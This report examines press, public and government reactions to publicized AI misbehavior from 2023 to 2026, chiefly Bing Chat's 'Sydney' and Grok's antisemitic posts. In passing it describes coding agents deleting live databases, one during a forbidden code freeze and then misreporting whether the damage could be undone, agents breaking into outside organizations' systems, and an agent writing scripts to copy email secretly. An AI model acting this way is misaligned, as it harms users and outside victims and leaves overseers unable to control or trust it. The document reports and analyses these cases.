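# Press, public and government reaction to repeated AI misbehavior, 2023 to 2026

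## Which episodes are in question, and what would count as a waning reaction?

The press has reported many cases of AI misbehavior since February 2023, when Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, insulted and threatened some of the people trying it out. Other companies' products have since posted antisemitic messages, deleted business records and generated sexualized pictures of real people, and in 2026 AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organizations. These cases also drew public comment and, in some cases, the attention of governments. It is less clear whether the later cases drew a weaker response than similar earlier ones and, if so, whether people had simply become used to such behavior.

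### How the systems work

Most of the products involved run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes replies by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A model can write in many characters, and the one it presents to users, with its name, tone and apparent opinions, is the chatbot's persona. The company shapes the persona partly through training and partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that is supplied to the model along with the user's messages.

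Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that a single sentence in a system prompt can fundamentally alter a chatbot's responses. When Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed an update that had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the instructions, including one that described the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."

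A chatbot's persona can also break down when nobody has edited anything. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on Bing Chat's first week, attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to match the user's tone. A persona breakdown is any episode in which a chatbot speaks in a hostile, hateful or bizarre character, whatever the cause.

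An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or changing files, as well as producing text. The user sets a goal and the agent works through the steps, often with nobody approving each one. An agent's mistakes can therefore go beyond the objectionable text a chatbot might produce and include deleting a company's customer records.

### The episodes

An episode is one publicized case, or a group of closely related cases, in which an AI system did something its maker or user did not want. The following are the main episodes and a forerunner from 2016.

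- March 2016: Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old girl, and shut it down 16 hours later because of its inflammatory posts, as Digital Watch recounts in *Not just bugs*.
- February 2023: Bing Chat, which Microsoft had originally named Sydney, turned hostile to users and compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, according to O’Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*.
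- February 2024: Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, some of which had been "inaccurate or even offensive," as Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, conceded on the company's behalf.
- Autumn 2024 to August 2025: families sued two chatbot makers over harm to young users, first Character.AI and then OpenAI, whose case Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes.
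- May 2025: Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on baseball and taxes, and cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, as Czopek records.
- July 2025: Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and took up the name "MechaHitler."
- July 2025: a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a trial by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, Fortune (2025) reported.
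- January 2026: after reports that people were using Grok to undress others in pictures and to make sexualized images of children, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X.
- April 2026: a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental firms, in a case that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates to April 24.
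- From July 2026: companies disclosed that agents had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the Hindustan Times recounts in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Some of these episodes fit the definition loosely. Grok gave users the undressed pictures they asked for, and the harm fell on the people in the pictures. The lawsuits are listed by filing date, months after the events, and they contain allegations, such as the claim by a teenager's parents that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach."

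Reactions to the break-ins should be measured from the date of disclosure, because people can react only to what they have heard about. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists cases from as early as April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models began reaching the systems of three real organizations from a misconfigured test environment. Intruders were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19. In late August, the research institute METR published its finding that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not the one or two that earlier accounts had assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A single episode may also produce several rounds of news as its scale becomes known.

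### Three reactions that can move apart

Press coverage is the easiest reaction to observe. If it had waned, a later episode of similar gravity would get fewer and less prominent stories, in more specialized outlets, over fewer days. Raw counts mislead when AI coverage as a whole is growing, so the share of that coverage matters too. Tone may also indicate a change in reaction. The AI Incident Database holds three reports on PocketOS, and the headline of one, from the gaming site PC Gamer, begins "Here we go again." The writer evidently expected readers to recognize the kind of event. But the site still ran the story, so the headline is at most a sign that such events had become less surprising.

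Public concern is what people outside the press and government feel and do about an episode, as seen in polls, complaints, angry posts or decisions to stop using a product. A waning reaction would mean that each new episode moved these measures less than the last comparable one did, even if people remained deeply worried about AI overall. A flat poll after an episode could mean that people have grown used to chatbot scandals, or that they were already so worried that their concern had little room to rise.

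Official action ranges from ministers' statements to investigations, fines and new laws. Signs of a waning reaction would be a longer delay before the first step, a weaker step or no step at all. Ofcom responded quickly in the January 2026 case. It contacted X on January 5, set a deadline of January 9 for an explanation and opened its formal investigation on January 12. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

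That speed depended on the law as well as on the regulator's alarm. Ofcom was enforcing duties under the UK's Online Safety Act that had been in force for less than a year, so it could not have opened the same investigation into Bing Chat in February 2023, even if the chatbot's insults had alarmed it. Sharing sexual images of children, or intimate images without consent, is also a crime in the UK, unlike a rude reply from a chatbot. A rise in official action between 2023 and 2026 may therefore reflect new powers and clearer offenses more than greater concern.

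A finding that the reaction has waned needs to specify press, public or government reaction, because the three may not rise and fall together. Courts and regulators work on their own schedules, regardless of press coverage. The suit against Character.AI, for example, dates from autumn 2024, and by August 2025 a judge had allowed most of the family's claims to proceed.

### The difficulty of comparing unlike episodes

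Habituation is a weaker reaction to a stimulus because people have met it before, with its seriousness held constant. Holding seriousness constant is difficult. A milder event should get a smaller reaction, so the drop alone is not evidence of habituation. A large reaction to a grave event also does not show that people have stayed alert, since the reaction might have been even larger had the same event come first.

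The episodes above differ in nearly every way that could affect the reaction to them. Bing Chat was open only to people who had come off a waiting list, while Grok's replies appeared publicly on X. Grok's owner, Musk, attracts coverage whatever the chatbot does, but few people outside the software industry would have heard of PocketOS. The victims also differed in how easily they could publicize what happened. In February 2023 they included reporters for the Associated Press and the New York Times, who could publish their own transcripts, whereas a car-rental firm that could not find its bookings had no such outlet.

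Companies can also cut an episode short. Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five exchanges per session and 50 per day while the product was still in preview, Google switched off Gemini's generation of images of people, and xAI took Grok's replies offline on the evening of July 8. A quick fix leaves reporters with less new material, so the story may fade without anyone having become used to AI misbehavior.

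Learning can also weaken a reaction. Lemkin told Fortune that he now understood better that AI tools "lie" and would have challenged the Replit agent's message that it had deleted the database, instead of relying on it. He got the data back himself. A user who has learned this will probably be less shocked the next time, partly out of habituation and partly because someone who checks an agent's reports and keeps separate backups is in less danger.

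Two pairs of episodes are the most comparable. The first is Sydney and Grok. Both were persona breakdowns in text chatbots from prominent companies, and observers already treat them as one series. Digital Watch covers Tay, Sydney and Grok in sequence, and O'Brien noted in 2023 that some people were comparing Bing Chat with Tay. Sydney was thus not the first of its kind, and any habituation could have begun before it. But Grok's content was worse. Bing Chat mostly abused the person it was talking to, in private sessions, while Grok's July posts publicly attacked Jews as a group, and one of them recommended Hitler's methods.

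Because Grok's posts were worse and more visible than Sydney's replies, a smaller reaction to them would be good evidence of waning. An equal or larger reaction would be hard to interpret, since the added severity might be hiding some habituation. A narrower check is to compare the reactions to Grok's posts in May and July 2025, when the product and owner were the same, although the July posts were also more extreme than those in May.

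The second pair is Replit and PocketOS, nine months apart. In each case a coding agent deleted a live database, a founder described the loss on social media, and headlines quoted a confession the agent had generated. The practical harm was greater at PocketOS, which had paying customers, whereas Lemkin was testing a product. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The PocketOS agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working on a test version of the software when it used an access key with overly broad permissions to delete the storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Railway later helped recover the data.

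The Replit agent's conduct, however, was arguably the stranger of the two. It made changes during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden them, and then gave him false information about whether he could undo the damage. Severity has at least two parts, the harm done and how disturbing the behavior was, and the two episodes rank in opposite order on them. Lemkin also runs a community for software founders, which gave his posts a ready audience.

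Even the severity of the harm is hard to judge from the standard records. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically detects incidents in news articles and summarizes them. Its entry on the earlier case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, although Fortune reported that the data was recovered. Anyone who ranked the two deletions by these summaries would overestimate the harm from Replit's.

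The break-ins of 2026 have no earlier counterpart on the list. A United Nations scientific panel, cited by the Hindustan Times, describes "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A chatbot's insults fall far short of that. The reaction to the break-ins can therefore show whether the press, the public and governments still respond to a new and serious kind of failure, but not how they would respond to another episode like Sydney. The incidents within the series also differ in severity, which makes the reactions to them hard to compare. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. If that drew less notice than the attack on Hugging Face, the absence of damage would be enough to explain the difference.

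## How did the press, the public and Microsoft react to Bing Chat's "Sydney" in 2023?

Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023, and ten days later capped conversations at five exchanges. Most of the replies that made "Sydney" notorious came during those ten days. The reaction to them is this report's baseline for judging the response to Grok.

### From the launch to the limits

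In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) promised to expand the preview to millions within weeks. Testers soon began posting strange exchanges. One user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. As Fortune (2023) reported on February 14, Bing replied that the film was not out yet, because February 12, 2023 came before its release date of December 16, 2022. The chatbot then scolded the user for not being "a good user."

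That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot. When he asked about its "shadow self," Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality a person hides, it said it wanted to be alive and listed destructive acts, including hacking and spreading misinformation. It later gave its name as Sydney, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to saying it loved him, according to an NPR report carried by GBH, the Boston public broadcaster.

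Microsoft first responded to the odd transcripts on the night of February 15. It wrote that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, thanked the people who had kept up two-hour sessions, and named "social entertainment" as a use it had not fully foreseen. The next day the Times published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). It also put the story on its front page, according to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023). On February 17 the Associated Press published its story about the chatbot comparing reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler. The chatbot had also compared him to Pol Pot and mocked his face, teeth and height, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft imposed its limits the same day the Associated Press story came out.

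Microsoft soon began to loosen its caps on Bing Chat conversations. In a February 21 post, *The new Bing and Edge*, it raised them to six exchanges per session and 60 per day because testers had asked for longer chats. A day later it announced that Bing Chat was coming to smartphones, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* The daily cap reached 100 on February 24, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). By June 1 users could have 30 exchanges per session and 300 per day, as Windows Central reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). The bad publicity had changed Bing Chat within days, but Microsoft kept expanding it.

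### Microsoft's claim of surprise

Microsoft's executives presented the hostile replies as rare and their discovery as a benefit of public testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that there had been "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. In May, when it widened access, Microsoft (2023) still described real-world testing as critical to the product's success.

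The replies may have been easier to provoke than this account suggests. O'Brien found the chatbot defensive after only a few questions about its past mistakes, and NPR's testers had strange experiences too. Microsoft had also received a warning on November 23, 2022, when a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed." Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the complaint on February 20, 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature under that codename in India in late 2020, but Mollman notes that Fortune could not verify Gupta's transcript.

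If the transcript is genuine, a member of the public found the fault, so Scott may still have been right about the laboratory, but Microsoft could have known about the fault more than two months before the launch. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, guessed that the complaint was so incomprehensible that nobody escalated it. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), Willison also relays a partial explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing. A user who sent rude or strange messages for several turns could confuse the model about who had said what, and it would then predict the user's next line instead of answering.

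### Who covered it, and in what tone

Technology reporters supplied most of the original material, but the story soon spread beyond technology coverage. It was most prominent on the front page of the Times. The South China Morning Post ran the Associated Press story in the gadgets part of its lifestyle section, under the headline *‘You’re lying to yourself’*. Willison's collection of early transcripts drew more than a million visitors and led to his first appearance on live television news.

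Judging by the dates of the main reports, the reaction was most intense for about ten days, from February 14 to February 24. NPR returned to the subject on March 2, but its story was about competition between technology companies and used the conversations with Roose and O'Brien as cautionary tales.

A Google News cluster of 27 headlines gives a rough idea of the coverage's tone. About a quarter stress danger or hatred, including one on the chatbot's wish to "steal nuclear codes" and create a "deadly virus." Roughly another quarter are about factual errors or Microsoft's efforts to restrain the product. Accuracy was already in the news because Alphabet's shares had fallen that month after an error by Google's rival chatbot, Bard. Most of the remaining headlines portray the chatbot as having a strange personality, and three of them use the word "unhinged," which suits both frightening and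 funny stories. Google's software selected the cluster, so the proportions may not hold for the coverage as a whole.

Journalists covered the same transcript both seriously and as comedy. Roose wrote that he was unsettled, while *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) treated the declaration of love as comedy for Fortune's business readers. *Bing Unbound*, published in an AI newsletter, included in its roundup of "wacky behavior" a threat to expose a user's personal information and ruin the person's chances of getting a job.

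### The Tow Center's count

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured chatbot coverage over the six months after ChatGPT's release, using online news from Media Cloud and television coverage from the Internet TV News Archive. It published the results in CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Online coverage of ChatGPT began to climb in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch. Around the same time, television stations began to air stories about chatbots nearly every day. Business channels, led by CNBC, gave the subject more time than cable news did.

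These figures don't measure how much coverage Sydney received. The Tow Center tracked ChatGPT, which many stories about Bing would have mentioned because Microsoft's product used related technology from the same developer, OpenAI. The rise also began in January, before the preview opened, so Sydney may have added to it but cannot have started it. CJR connects the rise with BuzzFeed's plan to use ChatGPT for content and the announcements of Microsoft's and Google's chatbots. The figures also don't show whether the stories were frightened or amused in tone, or merely about business.

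The Tow Center used interviews to assess the tone of the coverage. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, objected to stories that attributed thought to a tool, such as the Times's account of a chatbot wanting to "be alive." Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed breathless coverage partly on small newsrooms that needed traffic from search engines. Despite the heavy coverage, about half of voters in a Fox News poll that April said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

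### Testers wanted more, and critics blamed the release

Many people with access to Bing Chat were more annoyed by Microsoft's chat limits than by the chatbot's insults. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash against the restrictions on social media. Musk, who had often warned about AI, posted "BasedAI," apparently in approval, two days after the Associated Press story. But the testers had signed up for an experimental product that most of the public could not use, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how people in general felt.

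Writers on AI risk took the episode more seriously, though often without believing the chatbot meant what it wrote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the transcripts that week in *AI #1*. He thought Roose's questions had led to the disturbing answers, since a program that predicts text will supply dark wishes when someone asks what its shadow self would want. He worried that Microsoft had rushed out a system nobody understood well enough to control. He also observed that people who had not previously been frightened of AI now were.

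Mowshowitz reproduced a theory from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, about why Bing Chat behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Gwern proposed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a newer model than ChatGPT's, which Microsoft had hurriedly adapted using sample dialogues instead of that method. Roose later wrote that Bing Chat had run on an early version of GPT-4. This supports Gwern's claim about the model but doesn't show how Microsoft adapted it.

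Other critics objected without relying on a theory of AI risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, at first thought the Indian complaint was a hoax because he could not believe that Microsoft had gone ahead with the release after receiving it.

The alarm itself also drew a backlash. Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter, complained that Roose had left readers no wiser about how language models work. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), published by the AI Incident Database, explained the transcript as a kind of improvised performance in which Roose had set a scene and the program had played along. This answers the claim that Sydney had desires of its own, but not Narayanan's complaint, because a chatbot can distress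 or defame people while playing a part.

### What lawmakers did, and what else they were reacting to

There is no sign that any regulator investigated Microsoft over Sydney or any legislature passed a law because of it. The clearest official mention came nearly seven months later, at a Senate hearing on September 12, 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Senator Josh Hawley challenged Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Roose's conversation with Sydney. Smith replied that the company had fixed the problem quickly and added safety measures, according to KUOW, Seattle's public radio station. The hearing was about AI legislation in general, and Hawley used Sydney as one example.

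ChatGPT played a more visible part than Bing Chat in drawing Congress's attention to AI. In March, Nancy Mace, the chairwoman of a House subcommittee, read an opening statement written by ChatGPT at a hearing on AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing*. The Spokesman-Review reported that senators questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about disinformation and other issues in May, and that about 60 lawmakers met him during the same visit.

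In March 2023 an open letter signed by Musk and others asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It appeared about five weeks after Roose's column and addressed the future of the whole industry, while the complaints about Sydney mostly concerned one product. The episode may have made some readers more receptive to the letter, but Sydney's influence on the hearings that followed cannot be separated from that of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letter.

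Sydney's effect on chatbots is easier to trace. Besides the limits, Microsoft made Bing decline questions about its feelings. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose credited his column with leading other companies to strip their chatbots of strong personalities. He had heard that engineers at one company listed not breaking up his marriage as their top priority for a release. But he also pointed to cautious corporate customers and the fear of lawsuits, either of which could have made chatbots bland without Sydney.

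### Alarm or entertainment?

Roose remembers "wall-to-wall news coverage" and mentions in Congress, along with a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. He is not a neutral judge of his own column's importance, but M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, remembered the reaction similarly. Two years later, he wrote "We were up in arms" in *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited*.

The evidence that people found Sydney entertaining comes largely from testers, who asked for longer conversations after the worst transcripts had circulated. Willison, who did much to spread those transcripts, had called the chatbot's replies "weirder and more darkly entertaining" in a February 15 post. The publicity did not visibly drive people away. Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge*, a post on the first month, reported that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, helped in part by more than a million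 preview users. Some of those users may have come because of Sydney.

The alarm was real but less widespread than the coverage. It was strongest among reporters who had talked with Sydney and people who already worried about AI, and even Mowshowitz found much of the material funny. The episode can fairly be called a high point of fascination with a misbehaving chatbot, but calling it a high point of public alarm would require opinion data on the episode itself, which the testers' feedback cannot replace. Joking headlines about a later chatbot would be weak evidence that alarm had faded, because newspapers were already joking about Sydney in its second week.

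## How did the press and governments react to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025?

Governments reacted to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 8, 2025 much faster than they had to Sydney. Within two days, a Turkish court blocked some of the chatbot's content, Poland complained to the European Commission, and members of the US Congress wrote to Musk. But these steps did little to constrain xAI, which released a new model on July 9 and won a US military contract on July 14.

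### What Grok posted and what xAI blamed

Grok replies publicly when X users tag it. On the morning of July 8, an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently a fake meant to provoke outrage, celebrated the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. When someone tagged Grok, it pointed to the surname and added "every damn time," an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler," after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Users also got it to write rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest ways to break into his home. Members of Congress later wrote in a letter published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more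 than 100 times in an hour.

*MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives a timeline of the incident. At about 11 p.m. California time on July 7, an engineer accidentally changed the live code that controlled Grok's replies on X. Nobody at xAI noticed until the next morning, and the company switched off text replies at 3:13 p.m., more than 16 hours after the change.

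On July 12 xAI apologized at length, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The company blamed three lines in the outdated instructions. These told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said these lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already showed, including hate speech. A user who posted neo-Nazi remarks to provoke Grok was therefore likely to get similar remarks in reply.

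Reporters had at first suspected a different instruction, which xAI had openly added over the preceding weekend, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line on July 8. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz doubted that such a mild sentence could have caused so much trouble and guessed that xAI had also retrained the model. The company later denied retraining it.

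xAI had offered a similar excuse two months earlier. When Grok brought up "white genocide" and questioned the Holocaust death toll in May, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of its instructions and promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as The Intercept recalled in July. If that team existed, it missed the July change overnight.

### The first week

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts. Its head, Jonathan Greenblatt, wrote on July 8 that antisemitism was already "completely normalized on X" and that the chatbot would make it worse. NPR noted that the ADL had defended Musk earlier that year, when many other Jewish organizations had not.

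News organizations reported on Grok's posts the same evening. Bloomberg Government published *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) shortly after 9 p.m. US Eastern time. It included xAI's first statement, which said the company was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech. ABC News, a general news outlet, followed the next day with *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed* (Zahn, 2025). Sydney's odd replies, by contrast, had circulated among testers for several days before the New York Times put them on its front page.

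The first governments to act had mixed motives. The Turkish court acted after authorities complained that Grok had insulted President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). Grok had also made offensive comments about Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission on July 9, after both these comments and the antisemitic posts, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. He asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and warned that Poland could ban X, according to *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* from PAP, the Polish news agency.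 Because both governments had their own grievances against Grok, their speed doesn't reliably show how much the antisemitism alarmed them.

xAI kept to its schedule. It launched Grok 4, its new model, on the night of July 9. That day the new model gave "Jews" as its one-word answer to a question about who was primarily responsible for mass migration to the West, The Intercept found. Grok 4 also gave its surname as MechaHitler. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it had searched the internet and picked up the viral joke about the earlier episode, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. The publicity about one failure had helped to cause another. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on July 9 too, but there is no direct evidence that the posts were the reason.

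On July 10 about 20 members of the House of Representatives, nearly all Democrats, wrote to Musk. Democrats Tom Suozzi and Josh Gottheimer led the letter with Republican Don Bacon. The members called the posts "a new low for AI development" and asked what xAI had changed, why, and whether X had filters to keep such material from children. Jewish Insider published long extracts. The letter also made local news through News From The States, which covered Bacon's part and reported that some of the offensive posts were still online.

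### The Pentagon contract and the letters to xAI

On July 14 xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the department gave contracts of the same maximum value to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI also joined a federal purchasing schedule that made its products available to every government agency. A department representative said it was "excited to work" with the companies.

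The posts did not stop or visibly delay the defense contract. Officials must have begun choosing contractors well before July 8, so the award doesn't show that they had weighed the posts and decided they didn't matter. The contract also gave critics a new reason to write about the episode, because Grok's behavior now mattered beyond a social network.

A second congressional letter to Musk, dated July 21, came from a group of 14 senators and two representatives led by Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican. They asked detailed questions about xAI's testing, including whether the company had seen signs of antisemitism before releasing its May and July updates and which of the checks it promised in May were in place. They set a deadline of August 11. Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* linked the letter to the previous week's contract.

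Other lawmakers questioned the Pentagon about its Grok contract. Soon after the award, ten House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Musk could personally alter the answers of the version of Grok that the military would use, as Jewish Insider reported in *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*. On September 10, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth more questions, with answers due by September 24. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be accountable if Grok caused a failure, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a release from her office.

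xAI answered the House letter in August. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple." She wrote that the fault lay in the software connecting Grok to X and that the underlying model had remained unaffected. The company had deleted the instructions and added tests before release. Suozzi thanked xAI for a thorough response, while warning that AI companies had to guard against bigoted outputs. Lim's account fits the timing of the posts, but it can't explain Grok 4's answer about migration, which came after xAI had taken the faulty replies offline and from a different model.

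At a later hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen told Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, that xAI had "failed to answer any of" the senators' questions, according to *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*, from her office. She pressed him to promise that agencies would not use AI that spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. Kratsios did not directly promise this, but said the administration would carry out the president's order to buy truthful and accurate models, and that the outputs she described were neither.

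Letters like these have no legal force. Most of the signatories were Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers and could not issue subpoenas on their own. Wagenheim later wrote in *Senate Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI* that xAI had released an updated chatbot in response to the senators' concerns. The main corrections could not have been a response to the letter, because xAI had taken the replies offline on July 8 and described its fix on July 12, nine days before the letter's date.

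### What came of Poland's complaint

The European Commission confirmed on July 10 that it had received the Polish letter and was in touch with X (Euronews, 2025). It then called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting on July 15. The Italian politician Sandro Gozi had urged the Commission to begin a formal inquiry (Swindle, 2025, *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*), but it didn't do so that summer. On September 19, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to the Commission statement that IT-Online carried.

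Later, in November 2025, Grok allegedly denied that the Nazis had used deadly gas for mass murder, and a European Commission spokesman called its output "appalling" (Newman, 2025, *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*).

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, the transparency of its advertising and researchers' access to its data, not over Grok's posts. The fine settled only part of an investigation that had begun in 2023. X has challenged it in court with the support of the US government, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

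The European Commission did not open a formal investigation of Grok until January 26, 2026, more than six months after Poland had requested one. By then Grok's sexualized images of women and children had caused a new scandal. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions those images but not the antisemitic posts. However, according to SigmaLive's Greek-language report *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, the Commission's spokesman listed antisemitic content among the reasons for the case. The July posts therefore remained among the Commission's concerns and probably strengthened the case for acting, but the images seem to have turned inquiries into an investigation. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated Grok as a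 test that the Commission had yet to pass.

The Turkish court's order was the only binding official step in July, and it concerned insults to national figures and religion. There is no sign that any authority fined xAI or forced it to change its product over the antisemitic posts.

### Did everyone move on?

About a week after the posts, the Jewish news organization the Forward published *How Grok's Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment*. The Forward wrote that "everyone moved on" once xAI had fixed the fault. By its account, politicians had been largely silent, no government agency had announced an investigation, advertisers had stayed with X and celebrities had kept their accounts.

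The claim about politicians was too strong even then, because the House letter, the Polish complaint and the Commission's contact with X all came within two days of the posts. The claim is more accurate for the Republican Party, which controlled Congress and the White House. Bacon, Lankford and Representative Chris Smith signed letters, but few of their colleagues did. The Forward was right that no agency had announced a formal investigation.

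It attributed the quiet mostly to the risks of protesting rather than to boredom. The ADL had called for an advertising boycott of X in 2022, but in 2025 a Jewish organization that did the same would have risked a confrontation with the Federal Trade Commission, which was trying to ban organized boycotts of social media platforms. Groups that wanted to work with the White House on other matters also had reason to hold back. If this is correct, people may have been as angry as before even though they did less.

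Judging by the dates of the main reports, press coverage was densest from July 8 to 15, and the senators' letter revived it a week later. That peak lasted about as long as the one for Sydney, though nobody has counted the stories about either episode in a way that would allow a proper comparison. After that, journalists usually returned to the subject only when something new happened, such as xAI's reply in August or Warren's letter in September.

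Journalists and politicians continued to refer to the July posts in later months. *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (Foo, 2025), a Reuters report on the November remarks, summarized the July posts and xAI's promise to ban hate speech. A September 2025 headline, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office republished (2025), depended on readers recognizing the nickname two months after the posts. In February 2026, six Democratic senators cited the posts when they objected to reports that Grok would run on Defense Department networks, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026).

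Some accounts combined Grok's July posts with its earlier misbehavior. The senators' 2026 letter dates Grok's remark questioning the six million Holocaust deaths to the summer of 2025, although the chatbot made it in May. Euronews had made the same mistake on July 10, when it placed the remark among that week's posts.

### Grok and Sydney compared

Grok's posts were the more serious offense because they were public, attacked Jews as a group, and included violent fantasies about a real person who had not started the conversation.

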